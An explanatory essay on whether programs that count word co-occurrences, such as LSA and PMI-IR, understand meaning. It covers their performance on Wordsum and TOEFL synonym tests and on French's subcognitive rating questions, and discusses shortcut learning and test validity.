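# Passing semantic tests by word association: what similarity and vocabulary tests show about understanding

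## What word tests measure, and what counts as a shortcut

A semantic test is a set of questions about what words mean. The most familiar kind is the vocabulary test, where the test-taker sees a word and picks the closest match from a short list. Psychologists have given people such tests for about a century, and computer scientists have given them to programs since the 1990s. Some of those programs do well even though they store only a record of which words appear together. This raises the question of what we can conclude about a person or program from a correct answer.

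The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, includes a ten-word vocabulary test called Wordsum. The survey's administrators keep the real items secret, but *The Psychometric Properties of the GSS Wordsum Vocabulary Test* (Malhotra, Krosnick and Haertel, 2007) reprints the practice item. The target word is BEAST, and the options are "afraid", "words", "large", "animal" and "separate".

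One way to get this right is to know that a beast is an animal. Another is to count how often each option appears within a few words of "beast" in a very large body of text, and choose the option with the highest count. A program can do that with no information about animals. "Animal" would probably have the highest count, though "large" might come close, since writers often describe beasts as large. The answer sheet shows 4 whichever method produced the correct answer.

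### Coffee, cup and mug

*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) uses "coffee" and "cup" to separate two relations that ordinary talk of "related words" does not distinguish. Association, or relatedness, is the tendency of two words to occur together or to call each other to mind. Similarity is the degree to which two things share properties or kind, as a cup and a mug do. "Coffee" and "cup" are associated but not similar, because a cup is a manufactured object with a certain shape and coffee is a plant or a hot brown drink. Synonyms, which are words that pick out exactly the same things, are the extreme case of similarity.

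Association and similarity overlap a good deal. Hill and colleagues took more than 72,000 word pairs, which earlier researchers had collected by giving people a cue word and asking for the first related word that came to mind. They compared the strength of each association with the closeness of the two words in WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges words by kind. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly. So a rule that tracks only association should get many similarity questions right, because people often mention things of the same kind together. But it would go wrong on pairs like "refrigerator" and "food", or "lung" and "disease". More than a tenth of the pairs, including these two, scored below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

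Knowing both relations perfectly is not enough to have the concept of a cup. Having a concept means having the abilities it confers, such as sorting new cases, drawing inferences and explaining why something falls under it. Someone with the concept of a cup can decide whether an unfamiliar porcelain vessel with no handle is one, work out that a cup with a hole in the bottom won't hold coffee for long, and explain why a mug is similar to a cup and a saucer isn't. A table of similarity scores doesn't provide these abilities. You could learn from it that "cup" and "mug" score nine out of ten and still have no idea what either thing is for. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) likewise want a model of word meaning to do more than capture similarity. They want it to support inferences and to reflect the fact that if I buy something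 from you, you have probably sold it to me.

### Counting the company a word keeps

Counting works as well as it does because of a regularity in language. In the 1950s, linguists proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, a claim known as the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth summarized it as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Zellig Harris pointed out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in nearly the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. He proposed that the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the difference in their contexts.

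People also infer a word's meaning from the words around it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a reader who has never met the word "ongchoi" reads that cooks sauté it with garlic, that it is superb over rice, and that its leaves go with salty sauces. Having seen "spinach" and "chard" in similar sentences, the reader guesses correctly that ongchoi, which some English speakers call "water spinach", is a leafy green. The reader could now pass a synonym question about ongchoi without ever having seen the plant.

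Textbooks tend to cite Harris and Firth together. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, went back to the original texts and found two quite different theories. Harris wanted to study language from the inside, through the patterns in which its elements combine. He also knew that shared contexts can mislead, since "bumped into a pole" can describe hitting a post or, when spoken, meeting a Polish person by chance. Firth meant more by "company" than neighbouring words. His analysis began with the situation in which people speak, including the objects and actions around them, and a word's habitual neighbours were only one of several modes of its meaning. His slogan is therefore weak support for the idea that text alone determines what words mean, though people usually cite it for that purpose.

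Turning the hypothesis into a program starts with co-occurrence, the appearance of two words in the same document, passage or short stretch of text. A simple version looks at the four words on either side of the target. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, showing how often each word on the left had "computer", "data" or "pie" nearby:

| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
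| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is a word vector, a list of numbers that represents a word, based on the contexts in which it appears. A realistic vector of this kind has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most entries are zero.

To compare two rows, one could multiply them column by column and add up the results. The trouble is that common words have bigger counts and would score highly for that reason alone. Cosine removes the effect of size by dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, which leaves a measure of how nearly they point the same way. With counts, it runs from 0 (no contexts in common) to 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions). For "digital" and "information" the sum goes like this:

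- Multiply and add: 1670 × 3325 + 1683 × 3982 + 5 × 5 = 12,254,481
- Length of "digital": √(1670² + 1683² + 5²) ≈ 2,371
- Length of "information": √(3325² + 3982² + 5²) ≈ 5,188
- Cosine: 12,254,481 ÷ (2,371 × 5,188) ≈ 0.996

The same calculation for "cherry" and "information" gives 0.018. The program has sorted the words sensibly using only nine numbers.

Jurafsky and Martin call it first-order co-occurrence when two words often appear near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do. Second-order co-occurrence is when two words have similar neighbours, as "wrote" and "said" do, whether or not they appear near each other. "Coffee" and "cup" are an example of the first kind, while "cup" and "mug" are closer to the second. A high cosine between two word vectors means that the words have similar neighbours, so comparing vectors should come closer to measuring similarity than counting how often words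 appear together.

How close two word vectors are depends on choices such as the width of the window. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which the nearest matches for "Hogwarts" were the names of other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it was five. Opposites can have similar vectors at any width. "Hot" and "cold" both fit the gap in "the water was ___", as the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) point out, so their vectors are close. A high cosine may mean that two words are synonyms, opposites, or only related by topic.

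### Shortcuts

Whether counting is a fair way to pass a word test depends on what the tester wanted to find out. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on a standard test but fails under more demanding conditions, where the ability of interest would still succeed. As a toy example, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions and nothing useful about the shapes.

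At least three rules solve the original task. They classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give the right answers as long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a longer test or a higher score doesn't help tell them apart. The pictures have to be changed so that the rules give different answers. Varying the sizes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving the shapes makes the position rule fail.

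The same is true of the BEAST item. Knowing the word and counting its neighbours both lead to "animal", and a hundred more items would add nothing if the two methods agreed on every one. Testers can separate the methods with a control item, a test item changed so that the shortcut and the intended ability give different answers. For BEAST the options might be "beauty", "burden", "belly" and "creature". A program that counts neighbours could easily choose "beauty", because of "Beauty and the Beast", or "burden", because of "beast of burden". A program that compares vectors might still choose "creature", so detecting that shortcut would take a different item. Each control is designed for a particular suspected shortcut, so the tester has to think of the shortcut first.

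Shortcuts are hard to spot because people find it difficult to imagine solving a problem in any way but their own. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The story rests on a colleague's recollection. They also describe an imaginary student, Bob, who has memorised a chapter on Hannibal and beats Alice, who has tried to understand it, on a multiple-choice question about the number of elephants. They advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result well enough, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals in 1903.

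This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but it is easy to overuse. If a counting program passes a test, then counting is enough to pass it, but the next system to pass may not have been counting, just as Bob's marks don't show that Alice learned the chapter by rote. The definition also requires that a shortcut go wrong somewhere. Rules of association that never went wrong, on any case anyone could devise, would therefore not be shortcuts, and philosophers disagree about whether they would then amount to meaning.

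### Why ten words are enough for people

Social scientists put a great deal of trust in Wordsum, a ten-word multiple-choice test. Malhotra and colleagues found 38 studies from 1977 to 2000 that used it. Only seven treated it as a measure of vocabulary, while nine took it to measure verbal ability and eight general intelligence.

There is some evidence for this. Malhotra and colleagues cite a 1957 study that found correlations of 0.8 or more between vocabulary tests and longer intelligence tests. Khan's magazine column *WORDSUM & IQ & the correlation* uses a lower figure of 0.71, from a 1980 paper. Even at 0.71, scores on the ten-word test account for about half of the variation in adult IQ scores. The link is not limited to Wordsum. *Vocabulary and general intelligence* (2001) reports that vocabulary reflects general mental ability more than most of the abilities in test batteries do.

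A ten-word vocabulary test can indicate how much a person knows because of how people learn words. An adult speaker knows tens of thousands of words and picked up nearly all of them by reading and talking, along with a good deal about the things they stand for. Someone who knows one hard word usually knows many others of about the same difficulty. Cheating is also very hard for someone who doesn't know which ten words will come up, because they would have to study thousands. At five minutes a word, learning ten thousand words would take more than 800 hours, and the person would then have the large vocabulary the test is meant to detect. Memorizing just the ten answers would be much easier, so the administrators keep the list secret.

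The test is an imperfect measure even for people. Adding up the right answers assumes that all ten words measure one thing and deserve equal weight. Malhotra and colleagues report evidence that researchers do better to use only the variation the ten words share. They also think the test needs more moderately difficult words, because its current ones are either quite easy or quite hard.

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The counting program will give the same answer to BEAST every time, but that consistency isn't evidence that it knows what a beast is. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists check validity on a sample of people who represent those they mean to test. No program belongs to that population, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a program's score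 therefore need not mean what a person's score means.

Language models are systems that learn to predict text and answer questions when prompted. Researchers often test them without giving evidence that the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published tests and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity.

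The counting program has counts for the whole vocabulary, so ten right answers are a sign that it would get many other items of the same kind right. In people, right answers also nearly always come with knowledge of the things the words name. A person who knows "beast" also knows that beasts eat, breathe and may bite, and would recognise one in a field. The program acquired only the counts, so its right answers are not a sign that it has this other knowledge.

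### What "representing meaning" might require

People who argue about whether a program represents the meaning of "cup" are often asking for different things. Some want grounding, a connection between the word and actual cups, which might come through seeing cups, handling them, or belonging to a community of speakers some of whom do. Others care about inferential role, the inferences that the word supports, such as that a cup can hold liquid and that a cracked one may leak. Still others want an internal state that functions as the concept, one that is active whenever cups are at issue, whatever the wording, and that affects what the system does next.

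A system could have one of these without the others. A factory camera that triggers a puff of air whenever a cup passes has a connection to cups but infers nothing about them. A program with a few hundred hand-typed rules about crockery can draw inferences without any contact with crockery. An enormous table with every answer written out in advance would appear to make all the right inferences, though no state inside it would correspond to cups.

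A vocabulary item tests some of these demands much better than others. The test-taker sees only words and gives only a choice, so no item can directly check whether the test-taker has any contact with actual cups. Well-chosen items can test inferences, provided someone has considered what else would produce the same answers. To find an internal state, a researcher has to examine the inside of the system.

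## The TOEFL synonym test: passing a vocabulary exam by counting words

Many universities in the United States ask applicants from abroad to take the Test of English as a Foreign Language, or TOEFL. For years it had a synonym section. Each item gave a word and four options, and the applicant chose the option closest in meaning. In one item, the word was "levied" and the options were "imposed", "believed", "requested" and "correlated". In another, the word was "urgently" and the options were "typically", "conceivably", "tentatively" and "desperately". Someone who guessed at random would get about a quarter of the items right.

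The Educational Testing Service, which produces the TOEFL, gave Landauer and Dumais 80 retired items and data on how people had answered them. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) used the items to test latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method that grew out of software for finding documents. LSA builds a vector for each word in a large body of text from the text alone, without a dictionary or grammar.

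### From an encyclopedia to 300 numbers per word

The text came from an encyclopedia for young students. From each of its 30,473 articles, Landauer and Dumais usually took the first 2,000 characters, or the whole text if it was shorter. The samples were about 150 words each and 4.6 million words in all. They built a table with a column for each sample and a row for each of the 60,768 words that appeared in at least two samples. Each cell held the number of times the word appeared in the sample. The table had about 1.85 billion cells, and more than 99.7% of them were zero, since 4.6 million words can fill at most 4.6 million cells.

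Next they replaced each count with a weight:

weight = ln(1 + count) ÷ entropy of the word

The logarithm makes repeats within a sample count for less. A word that appears once gets 0.69 on the top line and a word that appears ten times gets 2.40, about three and a half times as much. Entropy measures how widely a word is scattered and equals −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the word's appearances that fall in each sample. A word spread evenly over 1,000 samples has an entropy of 6.9 and one spread evenly over ten has 2.3, so an appearance of the second word gets three times the weight. Scattered words get less weight because a word like "the", unlike "carburettor", gives a reader no clue to an article's topic.

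The third step, singular value decomposition, matters most. This standard technique in matrix algebra re-describes the table in terms of underlying dimensions, ordered by how much of the table's variation each accounts for. Landauer and Dumais kept about the first 300 and discarded the rest, which left each word with about 300 numbers instead of 30,473.

Throwing information away can help, and Landauer and Dumais explain why with a story about Jack, who looks down on three houses from a hill and phones Jill with his estimates of the distances between them. He puts house A at 5 units from both B and C, and puts B and C 8 units apart. Then he mentions that all three houses are on one straight road. Jill now knows that the estimates are slightly wrong, because on a straight road the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two. She changes them to 4.5, 4.5 and 9. Knowing the right number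 of dimensions lets her use each estimate to correct the others.

With words, the counts play the role of the estimates. "Gears" and "brakes" may rarely appear in the same article, so the original table records little connection between them, but both appear in articles about cars. Only 300 numbers per word are too few to record every article separately, so words that appear in similar articles end up with similar numbers. This can happen even if the words have never appeared together. LSA gave "perception" and "perceptual" a cosine of 0.84, although it had no information about their spelling.

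For each test item, the program computed the cosine between the stem (the word in the question) and each of the four options, then chose the option with the highest cosine. The encyclopedia lacked the stem, the right answer or both for six items, so the researchers gave the program a quarter of a point for each, the average score for a blind guess.

LSA scored 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. Applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. Landauer and Dumais had heard that this average was good enough for admission to many universities.

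The number of dimensions made a large difference. After correction for guessing, the program scored 52.5% with about 300 dimensions (64.4% uncorrected), 16% with the full table, and 13% with only two or three dimensions. The researchers found the best number by trying many and comparing the test scores, which they admit takes some advantage of chance, so the near-exact tie with the applicants is partly luck. But scores stayed high over a fairly broad range around 300, so chance does not explain the benefit of reducing the dimensions.

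Landauer and Dumais also found that more students tended to choose the wrong options to which the program gave higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.44 for the average item. Perhaps people who are unsure of a word fall back on something like word statistics. However, anyone should be more likely to choose a wrong option that is slightly closer in meaning to the stem, whatever method they use, so the correlation is weak evidence that the students and the program work alike.

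### A small claim and a large one

The "Plato's problem" of the title is the puzzle of how people know so much more than their experience seems to have taught them. For example, American schoolchildren of about twelve learn ten to fifteen words a day, mostly from reading. But they read about fifty paragraphs a day, and experiments suggest that they learn about one new word for every twenty paragraphs, which would account for only two or three words a day.

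Landauer and Dumais thought that the missing words might come from indirect learning, where reading about some words improves a child's grasp of others that the passage doesn't contain. To measure this in LSA, they replaced a test word with a nonsense word in a chosen number of samples, to control how often it appeared. They separately varied the number of other samples, which contained none of the test words. Scores rose as either number increased. They then fitted a formula to these results and applied it to estimates of what a child reads. Each paragraph added about 0.05 words to the simulated child's vocabulary directly and 0.15 indirectly, which comes to ten words a day. The match with real children depends on a long chain of estimates, but the experiment shows that LSA improves on a word when it gets more text without that word in it.

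Landauer and Dumais offer two readings of these results. The conservative one is that text alone, with the right analysis, contains a substantial part of the information needed to answer common vocabulary questions. The radical one is that LSA resembles a mechanism by which people acquire knowledge in general. The test score directly supports the conservative reading but gives much less support to the radical one. The researchers partly concede this when they note that a model could solve the same problem as a person, from the same data, in a different way.

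They also acknowledge that the program ignores the order of words in each sample, so it makes no use of grammar. It has no access to the parts of words, their sounds, or anything a person might see, feel or intend to do, so its words refer only to other words.

Landauer and Dumais argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss the result as a "statistical mirage". People also learn most of their words from other words, they say, and only a small portion of the vocabulary needs a direct tie to experience for the rest to be tied to it indirectly. They suggest adding pictures to the table as extra columns, so that "rabbit" and "hare" would become associated with pictures of rabbits, but they did not test this. No word in the program that took the test had a direct tie to experience, so the other words could not have an indirect one.

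### Sixteen seconds per question

Four years later, a much simpler program did better. In *Mining the Web for Synonyms* (2001), Turney describes PMI-IR, a short script that queried AltaVista, a search engine that then indexed 350 million web pages. The script counted how many pages matched each query and did a few divisions, without building a table or storing vectors. Each question took about sixteen seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the network.

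The "PMI" stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ p(stem and option) ÷ ( p(stem) × p(option) ) ]

Here p(stem and option) is the probability of finding the two words together. If the words appeared independently, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the score would be zero. All four options share the same stem, so p(stem) can't affect which one scores highest, and taking the logarithm doesn't change the order either. Without p(stem) and the logarithm, the score is p(stem and option) ÷ p(option), which is the share of pages containing the option that also contain the stem.

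In the version that did best, Turney counted two words as occurring together if they were within ten words of each other, and left out pages where either word was near "not". These are the figures for "levied", next to LSA's cosines for the same item:

| Option | Pages with the option | Pages with "levied" near it | Turney's score | LSA cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| imposed | 1,147,535 | 2,299 | 0.0020034 | 0.70 |
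| believed | 2,246,982 | 80 | 0.0000356 | 0.09 |
| requested | 7,457,552 | 216 | 0.0000290 | 0.05 |
| correlated | 296,631 | 3 | 0.0000101 | −0.03 |

About one in 500 of the pages with "imposed" had "levied" close by, against one in 28,000 of the pages with "believed". "Requested" shared more pages with "levied" than "believed" did, but it scored lower because it is a much more common word. The two methods ranked the options in the same order. (LSA's cosines can fall below zero because the reduced vectors, unlike raw counts, contain negative numbers.)

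PMI-IR got 59 of the 80 items right, or 73.75%. When Turney required only that the words appear on the same page, the score was 62.5%, a little below LSA's. Requiring them to be within ten words of each other raised it to 72.5%, and the filter for "not" added one more correct item.

Turney got a similar result on 50 synonym questions from an online quiz for learners of English, where each word appeared in a sentence. In one question, farmers "tap" maple syrup from their trees, and the options are "drain", "boil", "knock" and "rap". Out of context, "knock" and "rap" look like good answers. Turney's script found the word in the sentence most closely associated with "tap", which was "syrup", and counted only pages that also contained "syrup". Using context this way raised the score across the 50 questions from 66% to 74%.

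Landauer and Dumais had suggested that mutual information would do about as badly as their table did without the reduction, a score Turney gives as 36.8% before any correction for guessing. He thinks they may well have been right about how mutual information would do on the encyclopedia, and that PMI-IR succeeded by brute force because it had so much more text. PMI-IR also used much shorter stretches of text than LSA did. Since Turney changed both, we can't tell from his result how much each contributed.

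### Why synonyms appear near each other, and opposites too

The tendency of synonyms to occur together needs explaining, since a writer who has used "levied" has no need for "imposed" in the same sentence. French and Labiouse (2001) attribute it to style in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, a paper mostly about other kinds of question on which PMI-IR failed. Someone writing about a blunder doesn't want to repeat "blunder" in every sentence and so switches to "mistake", "slip", "mishap" or "bungle", which puts all these words close together on the page. Turney, who was interested in extracting keywords automatically, had found the same habit a nuisance because it splits the count for one idea among several words. "Levied" and "imposed" probably also occur together because lawyers like to use both at once, as in "taxes levied and imposed".

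So PMI-IR depends on how people write, which reflects meaning only indirectly. It can miss synonyms such as "overweight" and "corpulent", an example Landauer and Dumais mention, because a speaker will usually pick one and stay with it. Lemaire and Denhière, in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities*, tracked how the similarity of word pairs changed as a model processed one paragraph after another. They concluded that counting co-occurrences misses some similar words and makes other pairs look more similar than they are.

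Opposites are the clearest example of the second problem. French and Labiouse observe that writers compare and contrast things, so a page that mentions "father" will usually mention "mother" soon after. Turney found that his two simpler scores tended to rate opposites as highly as synonyms, so "big" might match "small" as well as it matched "large". He added the filter for "not" to reduce this. The filter gained only one TOEFL item, perhaps because it does little or because few of the items had an opposite among the options. Later researchers worked on separating synonyms from opposites with other methods and tests.

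### From 64% to 100%

The 80 items became a standard test for methods of this kind. ACL's *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, a page on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists about thirty results. These are some of them, with the range within which the true success rate probably lies:

| Year | Method | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | LSA on an encyclopedia | 64.4% | 53–75% |
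| 2001 | Search-engine counts | 73.75% | 63–83% |
| 2003 | A later version of LSA | 92.5% | 84–97% |
| 2003 | Several programs combined | 97.5% | 91–100% |
| 2012 | Counts of adjacent words | 100% | 96–100% |

Bullinaria and Levy achieved the perfect score in *Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (2012). They used about two billion words from British websites and, for each word, counted only its immediate neighbours, one on each side. They compared each count with what chance would produce, again using pointwise mutual information, and set all negative values to zero. This gave them a table of about 50,000 words by 50,000 neighbours. Then they applied singular value decomposition, as Landauer and Dumais had, but kept 5,000 dimensions and reduced the influence of the strongest ones. The strongest dimension mainly reflected words such as "thomas", "james",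 "dr" and "mr", which help identify people's names but are not much use for finding synonyms.

This success weakens the radical reading of LSA. Landauer and Dumais had attributed LSA's power to reducing the table to a few hundred dimensions. Bullinaria and Levy's vectors did well without any reduction, improved somewhat when reduced to several thousand dimensions, and did best when the dimensions that LSA relies on most were given less weight. PMI-IR has no dimensions to reduce. A good score on the test therefore doesn't depend on dimension reduction, the mechanism that was supposed to resemble the human mind.

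Bullinaria and Levy warn that treating 100% as the method's real level would be misleading. They had tried many settings, and with only 80 questions, some setting is likely to do unusually well by luck. When they chose the settings by performance on three other word tasks, they got 100% with the ordinary text and 97.5% with a version stripped of words like "the" and "of". Most other reasonable ways of choosing led to about 97.5%, or 78 items out of 80. They also found the TOEFL items noisy, and more sensitive to the settings than the other tasks.

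Tuning therefore accounts for perhaps two questions, and the amount of text matters more. With a cleaner collection less than a twentieth of the size, the best version of the same method scored 90%. According to the wiki page, two programs may score differently because of their texts and not their methods, and some researchers may have tuned their programs on the test. Low scores can also mislead. The page lists one program that uses a hand-built dictionary at 20%, worse than guessing, and explains that some such programs handle only nouns, while the test also has verbs and adjectives.

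### Longer tests

Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005), in *New Experiments in Distributional Representations of Synonymy*, addressed the shortage of questions by generating 23,570 new ones from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. Each question paired a word with one of its listed synonyms and three wrong options chosen at random. In one, the task is to pick the best match for "string" from "giant", "ballet", "chain" and "hat". They used only words that appeared at least 1,000 times in their billion words of news text, so that a lack of data could not explain a program's errors. With this many questions, the margin of error was about 0.6 percentage points.

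The researchers' best method, which compared words by their neighbours within three places on each side, scored 72% on the new test. The researchers averaged 88% on a sample of it. The same method scored 84% on a 298-item set of TOEFL questions, so the new test was harder even though all its words were common.

Words with several senses seem to be the main reason. "String" can mean a cord or a series, and its vector blends the neighbours of both, while "chain" is a good match for only one. Freitag and colleagues added up the number of senses that WordNet lists for the stem and the right answer. The total averaged 4.6 for the TOEFL items, 7.5 for their noun questions and 10.4 for their verb questions. The method scored 76% on nouns and 64% on verbs, and it did well where the words had few senses. The high TOEFL scores are therefore partly due to the choice of words. Research on the problem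 continues. *Corpus Derived Semantic Representations*, a page Bullinaria and Levy updated in May 2026, lists a new paper on words with several meanings.

Some answers on the new test could also be guessed from word frequency. Picking the most common of the four options, without using the stem, gets 35% right, ten points above chance. Words with many senses tend to be common, and they also have more synonyms, so they are more often the right answer.

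The applicants in the 1997 comparison were mostly second-language speakers, so outscoring them does not show that a program can outscore people in general. Levy, Bullinaria and McCormick (2017), in *Semantic vector evaluation and human performance on a new vocabulary MCQ test*, gave 200 new vocabulary questions to 85 British students who spoke only English. The students averaged 79%, and the best scored 97%. Five sets of word vectors, built from collections of two billion to 840 billion words, scored between 86.5% and 92%.

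Rare stems were harder for the students, however, but not for the vectors. Students got 86% of the items with common stems and 72% of those with rare ones. The vectors did about as well on both, and the set with the highest overall score did better on rare stems (95%) than on common ones (89%). Even the rarest stem had appeared 98 times in the smallest collection, which is probably more often than many of the students had met it. The best students and the vectors did share a few errors. Levy and colleagues suspect that in some of these items a randomly chosen wrong option was closer to the stem than the official answer was. If so, the questions were flawed, and the agreement is weak evidence about how students or vectors arrive at an answer.

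### What a perfect score shows

A score of 80 out of 80 shows that the counts contain enough information to answer every item. The test can still work well for applicants, for the same reason Wordsum's ten words do. An applicant who scores 64% can probably also follow a lecture or read a textbook. LSA also scored 64%, but it would treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical.

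Bullinaria and Levy's vectors hold a good deal of information about which words are alike, so their TOEFL score was not the result of a trick that works only on those 80 questions. The vectors also did well on other tasks. One used 530 words from 53 categories, such as flowers, insects and dances, and checked whether each word was closest to the centre of its own category. Even with the smaller collection of text, about 84% were, compared with about 2% expected from guessing.

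But answering a multiple-choice item takes very little of that information. The program only has to rank one option above three others, and for "levied" the right answer scored 56 times as high as the runner-up. A measure that couldn't tell synonyms from opposites or from words on the same topic would do just as well, as long as no wrong option was related to the stem in any of these ways. In the "levied" and "urgently" items, none of the wrong options is an opposite or a close associate of the stem.

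Strong associates make awkward wrong options even in a test for people. *The features of plausible but incorrect options* (Ludewig, 2023) discusses an item whose right answer is "monarch". If "crown" is also an option, some very able students may choose it, because people often use the word for something other than the object, and this makes the item worse at separating strong students from weak ones. A tester who wanted to catch a counting program would have to take that risk. If "taxes" replaced "believed" in the "levied" item, PMI-IR would very probably choose it, since governments levy taxes, while an applicant who knew the word "levied" would still choose "imposed".

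## Rating odd pairings: the exchange between French and Turney

Eleven years before Turney's synonym program, Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, proposed questions that, unlike TOEFL synonym items, can't be settled with a dictionary. One was "Rate banana splits as medicine", on a scale from 0 ("could be no worse") to 10 ("could be no better"). People can answer such questions without much effort, and French expected their answers to be broadly alike.

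French was writing about the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. French accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought that only a machine that had lived a human life could pass, which would make the test useless for finding any other kind of intelligence. He compared it to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders say a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, a test that helicopters fail and bats would fail too.

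### Why a list of facts would not help

French called a question subcognitive if the answers reveal the unconscious network of associations that a person builds over a lifetime. Before the test, his interrogator asks a sample of people fifty to a hundred such questions and averages their ratings. She then asks the two candidates the same questions and identifies as human the one whose ratings are closer to the averages.

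French would give dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places. Most people think of children hiding in piles of leaves when they see the two ideas side by side, though no definition of dry leaves mentions it. He would give radios 3 or 4 as musical instruments, since they make sounds and people listen to them. He also used made-up words such as "Flugly", which is a plausible name for a teddy bear because it brings to mind "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but a terrible one for a glamorous film star.

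A programmer couldn't poll people on every possible question and type in their answers, because there are far too many questions. Ten thousand nouns make almost 100 million pairings of the form "rate X as Y", and the supply of made-up words is endless. Storing a fixed set of properties for each category wouldn't work either, because what belongs in a category depends on the circumstances. French noted that shoes are not food, but might be to someone who hasn't eaten for ten days. He concluded that virtually the only way for a machine to get the associations right was to have experienced the world as people do.

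In this argument, French considers two sources for the associations, living a human life or having a programmer put them in. Turney replied that a program could extract them from what people have written.

### Coconut shells as musical instruments

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried PMI-IR, his search-engine script, on eleven ratings from a later paper, French's *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000). Banana splits were not among them, but three of the questions asked for ratings of things as musical instruments, this time from 1 to 10. For each one, Turney counted the pages that contained the phrase and the pages that had it within ten words of "musical instruments":

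| Phrase | Pages with the phrase | With "musical instruments" near it | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 0.00033 | 1 |
| radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 0.0012 | 4 |
| coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 0.0027 | 10 |

He gave the smallest share a 1 and the largest a 10, and placed the other in proportion:

radios: 1 + 9 × (0.0012 − 0.00033) ÷ (0.0027 − 0.00033) ≈ 4.3

An informal survey supported this order, and Turney reports that French himself seemed to find the answers human-like. Turney had fixed each formula in advance and allowed himself one try per question, to avoid adjusting the method until the answers looked right.

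Even so, this is weak evidence. The scale always gives one of the three items a 1 and another a 10, so only the order and the middle rating could have been wrong. The order depends on a few pages. If two pages had mentioned coconut shells near musical instruments instead of five, radios would have come first.

The other ratings are no better supported. Turney's program rated the smell of a wet bath towel and of a hospital corridor at 5 each, but 5 was the default for phrases with no relevant hits. To rate "Flugly" as an actress's name, he searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". The only hit near "actress" was a page about advertisements by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. French and Labiouse point out that "Fluviana", which could well be an actress's name, would have received the same score.

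Turney claimed only that a computer without a body could in principle give such answers. His results make that more plausible but don't establish it, because they cover only eleven ratings and include no proper survey of people.

### Lawyers, fathers and mothers

French and Labiouse then tested PMI-IR with their own questions, which asked for ratings of lawyers as various animals, objects and insults. They gave the same questions to 26 American undergraduates. The students rated slimeballs, bastards, sharks and dogs highest, and birds, kangaroos and telephones lowest. PMI-IR rated computers, cats and telephones highest. It gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, and rated bastards (1.15) about the same as kangaroos (1.17).

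In another test, the program rated ten men's names and ten women's names, first as names for a father and then as names for a mother. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99, and "John" was rated the best name for both. When the program rated Jewish and Arab first names as names for an Israeli minister and for a Palestinian minister, the correlation was 0.98.

"Father" and "mother" often appear on the same page, so a name near one is often near the other, and the program, as French and Labiouse explain, has no information that fathers are men. The scoring formula may be a second cause. In the "Flugly" questions, Turney divided by the number of pages containing the role, such as "actress", and not by the number containing the name. If French and Labiouse did the same, they divided the counts for all twenty names by the same number, and common names would score highly for both parents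 because they appear more often. "John", "Mary" and "William", which all got high ratings for both, are very common names.

The missing information is easy to find in text, in phrases like "his mother, Barbara". A program that checked whether a name came directly after "mother" more often than after "father" would probably sort most of the twenty correctly. The 0.99 is therefore strong evidence against this way of counting, but little evidence of what a better method could learn from the same pages.

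### Why "levied" was easier

PMI-IR could find "imposed" for "levied" because writers use synonyms near each other, but they have no such reason to mention medicine near banana splits. According to French and Labiouse, people rate such a pair by looking for a situation that fits both ideas, such as a doctor bringing ice cream to a child who has just had her tonsils out. The harder it is to find one, the lower the rating. PMI-IR can only count the pages where somebody has already mentioned the two together.

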